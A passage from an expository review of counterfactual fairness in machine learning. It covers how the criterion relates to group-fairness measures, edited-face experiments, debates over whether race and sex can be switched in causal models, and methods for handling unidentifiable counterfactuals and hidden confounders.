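Selection into the data has the same effect. Suppose that only students who score above 1 apply to the university. Then every applicant from group 0 has a U above 1, while applicants from group 1 only need a U above 0. The fair predictor gives every applicant from group 0 at least 2.5, but it can give an applicant from group 1 as little as 0.5. Fawkes and colleagues prove that truly counterfactually fair predictors are guaranteed to satisfy parity only under "ignorability under selection". This condition requires that, among the people in the data, the features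 each person would have in a given group are independent of the person's actual group. A full census or a random sample would meet it. Otherwise, parity requires the effects of selection to balance exactly, which Fawkes and colleagues see no reason to expect among law school applicants.

Fawkes and colleagues also prove a result that partly supports Rosenblatt and Witter. If an analyst fits a standard model, in which the background factors are independent of A, then any predictor that is fair according to that model satisfies parity on the data, even if the model is wrong. In the example with a cut-off score, applicants from group 1 score on average only 0.27 points more than those from group 0. A model fitted to these applicants would therefore estimate the effect of coaching as 0.27 points instead of 1. Its "fair" predictor would give the groups equal averages but greatly undercorrect for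 coaching. They conclude that in many applications the causal method achieves only demographic parity. This is a criticism of the models in use, and it gives no reason to think that a correct model would require parity.

The theorem is most useful for showing that a predictor is not counterfactually fair. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, if sex and admission have no hidden common cause, a statistical test for parity is also a valid test for counterfactual fairness. But because men and women chose different departments, Berkeley would fail the test even if every department treated them alike.

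### Matching the group criterion to the source of the bias

In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) argue that demographic parity is only one of several possible counterparts of counterfactual fairness. The right counterpart depends on how the protected attribute came to be associated with the recorded outcome, and they work out three cases.

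Suppose race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether a person commits one. Under this kind of measurement error, the part of a person's features that race does not influence is independent of race, so any predictor based only on that part satisfies demographic parity as well as counterfactual fairness.

**When data are selected based on the outcome, counterfactual fairness corresponds to equalized odds.** A hospital has laboratory results only for patients who were tested. Sick people and richer people are both more likely to be tested, so wealth and disease become associated among tested patients even if neither causes the other. A predictor that ignores the effects of wealth can still be associated with wealth, but only through the disease, which equalized odds allows.

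**When selection depends on the features, counterfactual fairness corresponds to calibration.** For example, a bank has repayment records only for its customers, and whether people became customers depended on their finances and their group. Financial strength may then differ between the groups, so a counterfactually fair model can fail demographic parity. But it is calibrated, because customers with the same prediction repay equally often in both groups. For yes-or-no predictions, this is the predictive parity discussed in the COMPAS dispute.

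Counterfactual fairness matches demographic parity if no open path in the causal graph connects the protected attribute A to the part of the features that A does not influence. It matches equalized odds if every open path between them runs through the outcome, and calibration if every open path between A and the outcome runs through those unaffected features.

Anthis and Veitch checked the rule on the Adult data, using an invented protected attribute so they could introduce each kind of bias themselves. The table shows how much the groups differ on each criterion for a counterfactually fair predictor.

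| Source of bias | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection on the outcome | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the features | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In each case, the predictor's violation of the expected criterion was close to zero, but its violations of the other two were large. A regulator who required demographic parity from the hospital or the bank would therefore reject a counterfactually fair predictor.

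The matches depend on strong assumptions. Anthis and Veitch assume that A has no common cause with the features or the outcome, and that its association with the outcome is "purely spurious", so that switching a person's group would not change the true outcome. These assumptions exclude the admissions model and the example of borrowers whom prejudiced employers turned away. The fair predictor in their experiment averages the ordinary model's predictions for A = 0 and A = 1, keeping the person's features fixed. In the admissions model, this formula gives 2X − 0.5. The total effect of A on that prediction is 2, which is worse than the 1.8 for the line fitted to X alone.

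Rosenblatt and Witter also assume faithfulness, which means that causal effects never cancel exactly. The coin predictor breaks this assumption because it satisfies parity only when U is 1 for exactly half of people. If U were 1 for 60 per cent, the predictor would give a 1 to 60 per cent of group 0 and 40 per cent of group 1. Such exact balance is unlikely to arise by accident, but, as Silva points out, an analyst who forces predictions to be independent of A creates it deliberately. Faithfulness is therefore a poor assumption for a predictor trained to satisfy parity, which is the case where their argument would most need it.

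### Edited faces

A test on real data requires counterfactual versions of real people. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, made such versions of photographs from CelebA and LFW, two public collections of faces. They gave an image-editing model instructions such as "turn the woman into a man" for 720 CelebA images and 632 LFW images. Five people then judged whether each edit had changed features such as facial hair and jawline correctly and left the rest of the face alone. The pairs with at least three favourable votes formed two datasets, CelebA-CF with 230 pairs and LFW-CF with 144. Five other people checked these pairs and judged, by majority vote, that the sex had changed correctly in 96.5 per cent of the CelebA pairs and 98.6 per cent of the LFW pairs. Hair colour and smiling had stayed the same in 96.0 and 93.8 per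 cent.

The classifiers had to recognise blond hair in CelebA and smiling in LFW. Counterfactual pairing, the main fairness method, is penalty training that uses edited photographs as the counterfactual copies. In the table, "changed" is the percentage of predictions that change after the edit. "Gap" is the equalized-odds gap in percentage points. It measures the largest difference between the sexes in how often people with the same true label get a given prediction.

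| Training method | CelebA accuracy | CelebA changed | CelebA gap | LFW accuracy | LFW changed | LFW gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.53 | 10.26 | 47.10 | 90.85 | 18.06 | 7.66 |
| Edited copies added | 95.41 | 4.65 | 44.71 | 90.34 | 12.15 | 7.86 |
| Pairing | 94.10 | 2.53 | 51.01 | 89.77 | 9.20 | 8.74 |
| Reweighting | 95.16 | 5.50 | 24.21 | 90.87 | 18.68 | 6.92 |
| Distillation | 93.08 | 4.44 | 13.23 | 89.26 | 7.94 | 1.88 |

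On CelebA, pairing cut the share of changed predictions from 10.26 to 2.53 per cent, and accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points. Pairing did not narrow the equalized-odds gap, which rose from 47.10 to 51.01. The rise may be due to chance, since the ordinary model's gap had a standard deviation of 5.57 over four training runs.

Jung and colleagues attribute this to traits that are correlated with sex but not caused by it, such as hair length. Women in the photographs usually have longer hair, but a beard or a jawline does not determine hair length, so the edited copy keeps the original hair. A classifier can give both versions the same prediction and still rely on hair length, which treats real women and men differently. Jung and colleagues prove an upper bound on a counterfactually fair classifier's equalized-odds gap, based on how much such a trait can change its predictions.

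They measured this reliance by lengthening or shortening the hair in 160 CelebA photographs. The edits changed 15.3 per cent of the ordinary model's predictions and 20.4 per cent of the paired model's. They suggest that a model which can no longer use signs of sex relies on the next easiest clue.

Their remedy, counterfactual knowledge distillation, uses the ordinary model as a teacher. It averages the teacher's internal representations of each original image and its edited copy, then trains a second model to reproduce that average for both. The averaging reduces the influence of sex, while the teacher's weaker reliance on hair length carries over to the second model. On CelebA, the gap fell to 13.23 points, changed predictions to 4.44 per cent and sensitivity to hair length to 10.9 per cent. Accuracy was 2.5 points below the ordinary model's.

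Methods designed only for group fairness can also reduce the share of changed predictions, but the effect varied between datasets. On CelebA, reweighting the training examples nearly halved this share and also halved the equalized-odds gap, while accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. On LFW, reweighting left the share at about 18 per cent. Jung and colleagues say that group-fairness methods had little impact on changed predictions, which is true of LFW but not of CelebA.

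The hair-length explanation also depends on what "sex" means. Jung and colleagues use the word for traits visible in a photograph. If it instead means the sex recorded in a person's file, social convention makes it a cause of hair length, and a true counterfactual image would also have different hair. On that definition, pairing removed only part of the effect of sex, so the remaining gap would not show that counterfactual fairness and equalized odds had diverged.

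## The objection that race and sex cannot be switched in a model

Jung and colleagues could turn a woman into a man in a photograph because they took sex to mean visible traits. A law school that wants a counterfactually fair model has to imagine much more: the record an applicant would have had after a whole life as a member of another race or sex. Some lawyers and philosophers deny that this makes sense. Their case combines three claims, and a person could accept any one of them without the others:

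- Nobody can specify an intervention that changes a person's race.
- Features such as neighbourhood and schooling are part of what race is, so a model should not treat them as effects of race.
- Choosing what to hold fixed in the comparison requires a moral judgement, which the method does not supply.

### Changing one person's race

The claim about interventions began among statisticians such as Donald Rubin and Paul Holland, who helped develop the standard statistical theory of cause and effect. They held that a cause must be something one could at least hypothetically do to a person, and their slogan was "no causation without manipulation". Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, uses a 1984 television sketch to explain the difficulty. In the sketch, the comedian Eddie Murphy put on white make-up to see how New York would treat him.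 The make-up changed how people saw him, but not the education, speech and humour that living as a Black man had shaped, so it is unclear who a white Eddie Murphy would be.

Many researchers reply that being unable to change race or sex in practice is little reason to deny that they are causes. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* calls the slogan "no causation without manipulation" a dogma that led to a "cultural prohibition" on describing sex or race as causes. Clark and Madelyn Glymour took the same side in a 2014 commentary, *Race and Sex Are Causes*. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) lists that commentary among works arguing that something can be a cause even if nobody can manipulate it. For example, researchers cannot make people smoke, but they can still estimate the effects of smoking. Kohler-Hausmann thinks the debate should not be about practical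 limits.

Kusner and colleagues addressed what a change of race would consist of by saying that an idealised intervention on race stands for many specific ones, such as changing how an employer perceives an applicant's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reject this as a convenient assumption, because people disagree about what race is and therefore about what it means to perceive it. They consider the views that race is biological, that it does not exist and that it is socially constructed. They conclude that perhaps only the biological view, which they call scientifically outdated, is compatible with counterfactual fairness.

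That conclusion is premature. The law school model needs a category that influences grades and test scores, and social convention can define one as well as biology can. Kasirzadeh and Smart also describe counterfactual fairness as keeping everything else about the person the same, but the definition allows every descendant of the protected attribute to change.

A harder problem for the idealised intervention on race is that specific interventions may have different effects. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a résumé. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" makes it more likely that the applicant is Black, and so does changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university. If an employer reacts differently to the two changes, the effect of race has no single value.

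Mossé and colleagues also describe when a single switch would be legitimate. Suppose a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Replacing a red object with a blue one stops the pecking whatever the shades, so "red" and "blue" are adequate summaries of the shades. Race would likewise be an adequate summary of appearance, ancestry, schooling and so on if every way of moving from one race to another changed the outcome by about the same amount. They call this condition causal consistency and say that whether race meets it is largely an empirical question.

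### What name-swap experiments show

Experimenters can change the signals of race that a decision-maker sees without changing anybody's race. In a 2004 study that Mossé and colleagues recount, Bertrand and Mullainathan randomly put Black-sounding or white-sounding names on résumés and sent them to employers. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more invitations to interview. Because the assignment was random, the names must have caused the difference. This answers the claim that no well-defined manipulation is available, at least for signals of race.

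A name can signal more than race. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, uses survey ratings in which people judged the name "Josué" to be much more foreign than white-sounding names, and somewhat more working-class. Mossé and colleagues think the same problem arises if race is replaced with perceived race, because an employer who perceives an applicant's race differently may also interpret the school and work history on the résumé differently.

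Kohler-Hausmann accepts that these experiments can provide evidence of discrimination but disputes why they do. She thinks they are convincing because most people already believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment. The distinction matters in court because, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) point out, such studies could establish or discredit a claim if judges equate discrimination with the effect of perceived race.

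Like the word swaps in online comments and biographies, these experiments leave the attribute's other effects unchanged. The 50 per cent figure shows that employers responded to the names, but it does not measure how race had shaped anyone's qualifications.

### Is neighbourhood an effect of race or part of it?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann mainly argue against modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal diagram represents a separate mechanism that can be changed without disturbing the others. In their example, Sunday Mass and the authority of the Pope are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, rather than effects of it. Philosophers call this a constitutive relation. If all Catholics began attending Saturday services at a synagogue instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing, and there would be no reason to expect being Catholic to have the same effects.

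They make the same argument about the Berkeley admissions data. Pearl's diagram has an arrow from sex to choice of department, but they argue that more men than women applying to study mathematics is part of what sex means in our society. On this view, asking how Berkeley would treat women if equal numbers of men and women applied is like asking how water would behave without one of its hydrogen atoms. Removing the atom leaves a hydroxide ion, which has different properties.

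A small example shows what is at stake for a predictor. Suppose that a lender's diagram has one arrow from race to neighbourhood and another from neighbourhood to a risk score. Let A be 1 for Black applicants and 0 for white ones, and let N measure how disadvantaged an applicant's neighbourhood is:

N = 2A + U and risk score = N.

A Black applicant with N = 3 has U = 1, so under the model she would have lived in a neighbourhood with N = 1 if she had been white. If the lender treats neighbourhood as an unfair effect of race, it removes 2 points from her score and keeps the 1 point that comes from U. If the lender treats neighbourhood as a fair effect, it keeps all 3 points.

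Now suppose that neighbourhood is part of race. The diagram then has one box for both, with one arrow to the risk score. Subtracting 2A no longer separates race from the rest of the score, because the remaining point still depends on where the applicant lives. Using neighbourhood now means acting on race, so all 3 points need a moral justification, including the 1 point that would have been allowed under counterfactual fairness. Path-specific methods have the same difficulty because, as Phenomenal World (2019) describes them, race is still "toggled white or black atop a causal diagram".

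Courts face a similar choice. Kohler-Hausmann notes that American sentencing rules once treated crack cocaine 100 times as severely as powder cocaine. Many courts ruled that the public image of crack as a "black drug" was irrelevant to whether the rule had a discriminatory purpose. They treated the drug as separate from race and merely correlated with it. She thinks nobody who believes race is socially constructed can separate the two this way, and she rejects the usual distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact for the same reason.

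Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the patterns in jobs, housing and education that causal diagrams list as effects of race and sex are part of what race and sex are. They give the example of an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. This would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but it would not be discrimination in the sense that concerns the law, because attached earlobes have no social significance. Race and sex have social significance, they argue, because of those patterns.

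The example explains why race deserves protection and earlobes do not, but a trait can deserve protection because it has had serious effects, such as segregated housing, without those effects being part of the trait. Counterfactual fairness also changes only one applicant's group and leaves society as it is, so mathematics would still attract more men than women. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree that one lapsed Catholic does not change what Catholicism is, but they answer that researchers study individual cases to learn about categories in general, and that at this level a category cannot be separated from its constituents. Their answer is a stronger objection to estimating how a whole group would fare under different conditions than to asking about one applicant.

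Mossé and colleagues try to keep both the constitutive view and the causal model by putting race in one model and its constituents in another, with a rule that translates between them. Modularity then has to hold only within each model. Changing the name on a résumé can also change the race it implies, just as changing crimson to cyan changes red to blue. In the lending example, race could include neighbourhood and still cause a lender to refuse a loan.

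Their approach also separates two questions about discrimination:

- Would the lender have approved this applicant if she had been white?
- Would the lender have approved her if being Black had carried a different social meaning, for example if it had no connection with poor neighbourhoods?

The second question resembles the one that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to ask, and Mossé and colleagues show that it is causal too. However, the approach does not provide the rule for translating constituents into race, so people who disagree about whether neighbourhood belongs in that rule will still build different models.

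The critics also do not offer a replacement that a lender could use. Kohler-Hausmann defines discrimination as acting on or reproducing some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. Applying this definition requires an account of what the category is and a theory of what is fair, and she deliberately leaves both to other work.

### Choosing the comparison

Even people who agree that race and sex are causes may disagree about what to hold fixed when they switch one. Kasirzadeh and Smart trace this problem to the philosophy of counterfactuals, in which "if she had not been Latina" refers to the imaginary worlds most similar to ours in which she is not Latina. Similarity is vague, so the same statement can be true under one standard and false under another. Pearl answers that people share a mental model of how the world works. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people see society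 from different positions, and they want designers to state and defend their choices openly.

The US Supreme Court's 2020 decision in *Bostock v. Clayton County* shows how much can depend on the choice of comparison. An employer had fired a man for being gay. As Mossé and colleagues recount, the majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and ruled that the firing was sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

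An analyst building a causal model would face the same choice when deciding whether the background factor is attraction to men or attraction to one's own sex. The usual assumption that background factors are independent of A favours the dissenters' comparison, because attraction to men is far more common among women. The firing would then count as counterfactually fair, even though the Court held that it was illegal. Kusner and colleagues give a moral reason for protecting people from the effects of their sex, but it does not determine which comparison to make.

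Leavitt's July 2026 paper is the most direct recent reply to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who discussed a prosecutor reading the files of a Black suspect and a white suspect, both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. Holding the location fixed makes the white suspect unusual. Leavitt proposes that a researcher could instead have the white suspect arrested on the wealthy and largely white Upper East Side. The comparison is still causal because it concerns how the same prosecutor would respond to two different files, and it is well defined because descent determines who counts as Black or white, wherever the arrest takes place.

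Leavitt shows the difference by reanalysing an experiment by Zárate and colleagues, in which Hispanic adults rated a fictional politician from 0 to 1. The politician was either Josh Martin, described as white, or Josué Martínez, described as Latino. The table covers the versions of the politician's speech that included some Spanish. Its last column shows how often real candidates for the House of Representatives who advertised in Spanish between 2010 and 2018 used a native accent.

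| Candidate | Rating, American accent | Rating, native accent | Real candidates with a native accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.49 | 0.63 | 4% |
| Hispanic | 0.49 | 0.62 | 83% |

With the accent held fixed, the candidate's ethnicity has almost no effect, averaging −0.01. If each candidate has the mix of accents typical of their ethnic group, the Hispanic candidate averages 0.60 and the white one 0.50, an effect of 0.10. Leavitt concludes that both numbers are valid causal effects and that the choice between them depends on what one thinks an ethnic category is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann maintain that research into the effects of race cannot be separated from moral questions. Leavitt accepts that choosing which effect to study is often a moral decision, but argues that estimating the chosen effect is not.

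This is a good answer to the claim that a socially constructed category cannot have causal effects, but it is less useful for counterfactual fairness. If the decision-maker is a predictive model and the weights come from its real applicants, Leavitt's second kind of effect is the gap between the groups' average predictions, which is zero under demographic parity. The first kind is zero for any model that ignores the protected attribute. Counterfactual fairness depends instead on how one person's record would have differed if their race or sex had been different, and we cannot learn that by randomly assigning files to decision-makers.

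## Whether the counterfactuals can be known

Even if it makes sense to imagine switching a person's race or sex, an analyst with unlimited data may be unable to work out what that person's record would have been in the other group. Researchers call a quantity identifiable if the available data determine it under the stated assumptions. Individual counterfactuals are often not identifiable unless the analyst adds assumptions that no data can check.

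### Two models that fit the same data

Call the admissions model, X = U + A, the shift model. Its rival, the mirror model, is the one that Kher and colleagues' training conditions could not exclude. In it, coaching reverses the order of the students:

X = U if A = 0, and X = 1 − U if A = 1.

Both models predict scores with a mean of 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1, and a variance of 1 in each. Assigning students to the groups at random would produce the same two distributions under either model, so such an experiment could not distinguish between them. But the models give different counterfactual scores for the student with X = 1.5 and A = 1.

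| Model | The student's U | Score in group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mirror | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | −0.5 |

The predictor 2(X − A) + 0.5 is counterfactually fair in the shift model. In the mirror model, this student's prediction would fall from 1.5 to −0.5, and the total effect over all students is about 3.2. Later grades don't distinguish the two models either, because the mirror model also reproduces those grades if U raises them in group 0 and lowers them by the same amount in group 1.

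Silva's ρ, the correlation between a student's scores in the two groups, ranges from −1 in the mirror model to 1 in the shift model.

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, use a similar pair of models to warn that a neural causal model trained to reproduce the data could learn either one, even if the analyst knows the causal graph and there are no hidden common causes. They also prove that the data determine the counterfactuals if a single background factor drives the variable and always pushes it in the same direction, whatever the group. Each person then keeps the same percentile when the group changes, so a score of 1.5 in group 1, which is at the 69th percentile, becomes 0.5 in group 0, as in the shift model.

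This guarantee no longer holds when several background factors drive a variable, as when a test score depends on both talent and how well a student responds to coaching. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman show how to construct other models that fit the same data but give different counterfactuals. They suggest estimating how large the resulting error could be, so that the analyst can decide whether it is tolerable.

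Anyone who knows schools would reject the mirror model, because it implies that coaching turns the weakest students into the strongest. But that knowledge comes from outside the data, and for many effects of race or sex, nobody has knowledge that firm.

### Fairness in several models at once

An analyst who cannot choose between causal models could try to make predictions that are fair under all of them. *When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) proposes this for cases where experts disagree. In its example, a university predicts which students will graduate on time. One expert may think that race affects study hours only because some students need a job, while another thinks that race also affects study hours directly. Experts can also disagree about which unobserved causes exist, or about which effects of race a fair model should remove.

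Exact fairness in every model is usually too strict a requirement. In the shift model, a group 1 student with a score of 1.5 must get the same prediction as a group 0 student with 0.5. In the mirror model, that student must get the same prediction as a group 0 student with −0.5. A predictor that is fair in both models must therefore give the same prediction for scores of 0.5 and −0.5 in group 0, and likewise for 2 and −2. The most accurate such predictor predicts 0.5 for everybody, and its excess risk is 4.25, compared with 0.25 for the predictor that is fair in the shift model alone.

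Russell and colleagues therefore allow a prediction to change by up to ε, and allow larger changes with a probability of at most δ. Training minimizes

prediction loss + λ · Σⱼ average of max(0, |Ŷ − Ŷⱼ′| − ε),

where Ŷⱼ′ is the prediction for the person's counterfactual record in model j. Changes smaller than ε cost nothing. The analyst then looks for the smallest λ that meets the fairness condition, since a larger one would lose accuracy for no reason.

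One could instead average over the models, weighting each by its probability. Russell and colleagues reject this because the averaged prediction could be badly unfair in one of the models, or even in all of them. A regulator may also want a limit on the worst case.

They tested the method on Black and white law students, using the latent-knowledge and residual models from the 2017 paper, and on the COMPAS data with two graphs that differed in some arrows. They required the condition to hold for 95 per cent of people in both models. On the law school data, tightening ε raised the prediction error towards that of a constant predictor. On COMPAS, the predictors clearly beat a constant one even when δ was small, and their accuracy approached that of the unconstrained model as ε grew.

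The method protects people only if at least one of the models it considers is close to the truth. Both law school models assume that race is independent of the background factors, so a predictor that is fair under both offers no protection if that assumption is wrong.

### Bounds on unfairness

Another response is to calculate the range of unfairness that the data allow. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, assume that the analyst knows the causal graph but not the equations, that all variables are categorical and that there are no hidden common causes. They prove that the counterfactual is unidentifiable exactly when a person's profile includes a variable that the protected attribute influences and that in turn influences the prediction. The problem can therefore arise for one applicant with a known test result, but not for an average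 over the whole population.

Researchers can bound the effect of changing a person's sex by replacing an unknown counterfactual feature with its best and worst values. Suppose a woman passed a test, and the model approves 80 per cent of women who pass, 90 per cent of men who pass and 30 per cent of men who fail. If she had been a man, she would have either passed or failed, so her chance of approval would have been between 30 and 90 per cent. Switching her sex could therefore have lowered her chance by as much as 50 percentage points or raised it by as much as 10.

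The data can narrow this range. If 80 per cent of women and 90 per cent of men pass, at most 10 per cent of women would have failed as men. Even if all of these women actually passed, at least 87.5 per cent of the women who passed would also have passed as men. Their average chance of approval as men is then between 82.5 and 90 per cent, so the model disadvantages them by 2.5 to 10 points. *PC-Fairness* treats bounding as a constrained optimization problem, which can use such information, and also covers path-specific effects.

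Wu and colleagues also use their bounds to correct a trained classifier. A linear program finds the probabilities of changing its decisions that keep both bounds within 0.05 of zero with the least loss of accuracy. They tested this on 100,000 artificial records with known counterfactuals. The true unfairness lay within the bounds for all four profiles they examined. For one profile, the bounds ran from −0.082 to 0.147, so they could not show which group the outcome favoured.

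| Method, with logistic regression | Largest true unfairness of any profile | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.000 | 60.4% |
| Non-descendants only | 0.000 | 56.6% |
| Residuals (additive errors) | 1.000 | 59.7% |
| Bounds and linear program | 0.049 | 62.5% |

The residual method failed completely for one profile because its equations were wrong for these data. The corrected classifier was more accurate than the ordinary one, probably because logistic regression fitted the randomly generated relationships poorly. With a more flexible classifier, the correction lowered accuracy from 65.8 to 62.5 per cent. On the Adult data, it lowered the accuracy of logistic regression from 77.2 to 69.5 per cent.

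These bounds still require a correct graph. Causal discovery algorithms try to learn one by looking for graphs that imply the pattern of independence between variables found in the data. Several graphs usually fit, so the direction of some arrows remains unknown. *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs* (Su, Tan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the features into definite, possible and impossible descendants of the protected attribute, then calculates bounds that allow for every combination of possible descendants. This requires learning only the part of the graph around the protected attribute, which limits the effect of errors elsewhere.

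In a test with 20 variables, Su and colleagues' bounds contained the true value for all four profiles, but three of the four ranges also contained zero. Correcting a classifier with these bounds on the Adult data reduced measured unfairness from 0.193 to 0.043, while accuracy fell from 78.7 to 75.3 per cent. This result is less informative than the artificial tests because Su and colleagues had no true graph to check against for the real datasets, so they picked one at random from those their discovery algorithm could not rule out.

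In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) also learn candidate graphs, including graphs with hidden common causes, and discard those that conflict with knowledge of the field. For each remaining graph, they repeatedly sample models that fit the data and calculate the unfairness in each, which gives a range rather than a single figure. In COMPAS scores, they found a direct effect of age, with lower scores for older defendants, and a positive spurious effect of being African-American. Counterfactual fairness does not forbid spurious effects, so the finding about race is not evidence that the score violates it.

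### Hidden common causes

A hidden common cause can make a correction worse than no correction. Suppose family wealth affects both a student's group (A) and test score (X), and explains 0.6 of the one-point gap between the groups, so that coaching adds only 0.4 points. An analyst unaware of wealth's role sees the same data as if coaching caused the whole gap, and still subtracts a full point. The resulting, supposedly fair predictor, 2(X − A) + 0.5, has a total effect of magnitude 1.2, compared with only 0.2 for the ordinary predictor, 2X − A.

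Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, ask how strong a hidden cause would have to be to seriously undermine counterfactual fairness. They return to the law school data and assume that race influences earlier grades and LSAT scores, and that grades also influence LSAT scores. The analyst trains a fair predictor on the residuals as if they were independent. A second model then lets the residuals have a correlation p, as they would if a hidden cause affected both grades and LSAT scores. The analyst treats this second model as the truth, uses it to generate counterfactual students, and measures how much their predictions change. Repeating this for every p up to a chosen limit gives the worst case.

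The correlation p cannot be estimated from the data, so an expert has to judge which values are plausible. One can also choose a level of unfairness that would be unacceptable and find the smallest correlation that would produce it. With more than two features, the correlations constrain one another and a simple search takes too long, so the method uses gradient-based optimization.

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues found that even strong hidden causes harmed their fair predictors less than they did predictors that used all the features, with or without the protected attribute. This is encouraging for the residual method, but the test covers only additive, normally distributed errors and, in the law school example, only hidden causes shared by the two scores. It would miss the family wealth in the admissions example, because wealth there affects group membership.

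Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, derive bounds on the direct, indirect and spurious effects when hidden causes are present. Part of the calculation uses people's known outcomes in their own group. Suppose the two groups are the same size and 70 per cent of group 0 get a favourable outcome. Suppose also that, allowing for hidden causes, between 50 and 60 per cent of the whole population would get one if everybody were in group 0. The figure for the people now in group 1 must then be between 30 and 50 per cent. This range is twice as wide as the one for the whole population because all the uncertainty is about half the people.

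### Preparing for the worst of two counterfactuals

Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2026) state in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* that no method can reliably achieve counterfactual fairness, "even with infinite data", without assumptions that make counterfactuals identifiable. Their method's assumptions leave exactly two possibilities for a feature with a single background factor. The person either keeps the same percentile in the other group or, as in the mirror model, moves to the reversed percentile. For the student with a score of 1.5, these give the earlier answers of 0.5 and −0.5.

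Their generative counterfactual fairness network trains in two stages:

1. A generator network takes a person's record and produces the features that person would have in each group. A discriminator network sees the real features next to the generated counterfactual ones and tries to tell which are real. The generator learns to defeat it, and so to produce features that are realistic for the other group.
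2. A prediction model learns from the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the squared gap between a person's actual and counterfactual predictions. The analyst trains ten generators, and the penalty uses whichever one makes the model look least fair.

An earlier version of the paper (2023) proves that the generator's error, multiplied by a constant, and the gap in the penalty together limit the true unfairness. This guarantee holds only if at least one generator has found the right counterfactual. Ten separately trained generators will not necessarily find both possible answers, and might all produce the same wrong one. If they find both and the two are far apart, a large penalty pushes the model towards giving everybody the same prediction. The 2023 version notes that the answers are close together when a feature varies little within each group.

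The same version reports tests on 101,570 law school records simulated from the LSAC data, where the true counterfactuals are known. Each method's score was its accuracy minus a multiple of its unfairness, and the network beat the earlier methods by up to about 30 per cent. On real COMPAS data, the network predicted reoffending with 67.5 per cent accuracy, against 66.4 per cent for the official score, and reduced the share of Black defendants wrongly rated high-risk from 42.0 to 35.2 per cent. The COMPAS comparison gives little evidence about counterfactual fairness, since nobody knows these defendants' true counterfactuals.

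### Learning without a causal graph

Two methods promise counterfactual fairness without asking the analyst for a graph at all. One is CLAIRE, from *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*. The paper motivates it with a case in which race influences education, education determines salary and salary determines what car a person buys. An analyst who mistakes the car for a cause of salary, unaffected by race, will treat it as a safe input. Suppose the predictor is

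Ŷ = w₁ · education + w₂ · car + w₃ · race,

and that switching race changes education, salary and car by one unit each. The true change in the prediction is |w₁ + w₂ + w₃|, but a penalty based on the wrong graph measures |w₁ + w₃|. A predictor that uses only the car then looks perfectly fair.

CLAIRE makes each counterfactual record by averaging 20 copies from an autoencoder whose code is independent of group. It then trains a second network to turn the features into a representation that is similar for the real and counterfactual records. A penalty discourages the use of features whose relationship with the outcome varies between groups. This should exclude the car if, as CLAIRE assumes, only the direct causes of salary have the same relationship with salary in every group. CLAIRE also assumes that nothing causes the protected attribute.

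In a simulated test, the researchers reversed the causal arrow between the outcome and one of its effects. The table compares CLAIRE with a predictor that infers background factors from a supplied graph. The last column gives the distance between predictions in different counterfactual worlds, which is zero for a fair predictor.

| Method | Prediction error (RMSE) | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct graph supplied | 1.34 | 3.07 |
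| Wrong graph supplied | 1.30 | 3.79 |
| CLAIRE with distribution matching | 1.32 | 2.63 |
| CLAIRE with an adversary | 1.31 | 2.58 |

The wrong graph made predictions less fair but more accurate, so an analyst who judged graphs by accuracy would have chosen it. Even with the correct graph, the distance remained well above zero, presumably because of estimation error.

On the law school data, CLAIRE's error was 0.909, the same as the unaware model's and lower than the latent-knowledge predictor's 0.932. On Adult, its accuracy was 78 per cent, against 81.5 per cent for the full model and 74.5 per cent for a constant prediction. It scored well on fairness in both tests, but the counterfactuals treated as true came from causal models that earlier researchers had assumed.

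FairPFN, the other method, replaces the analyst's knowledge with experience of simulated worlds. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, that takes a whole table of data as its input and makes predictions without further training. Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *FairPFN*, trained it on about 1.5 million random causal systems, which took roughly three days on one graphics card. For each system they proceeded as follows:

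1. Generate a table in which a yes-or-no protected attribute influences the features and the outcome.
2. Cut every arrow that leaves the protected attribute and generate the outcomes again. These are the fair outcomes.
3. Show the transformer the biased table, and train it to predict the fair outcomes.

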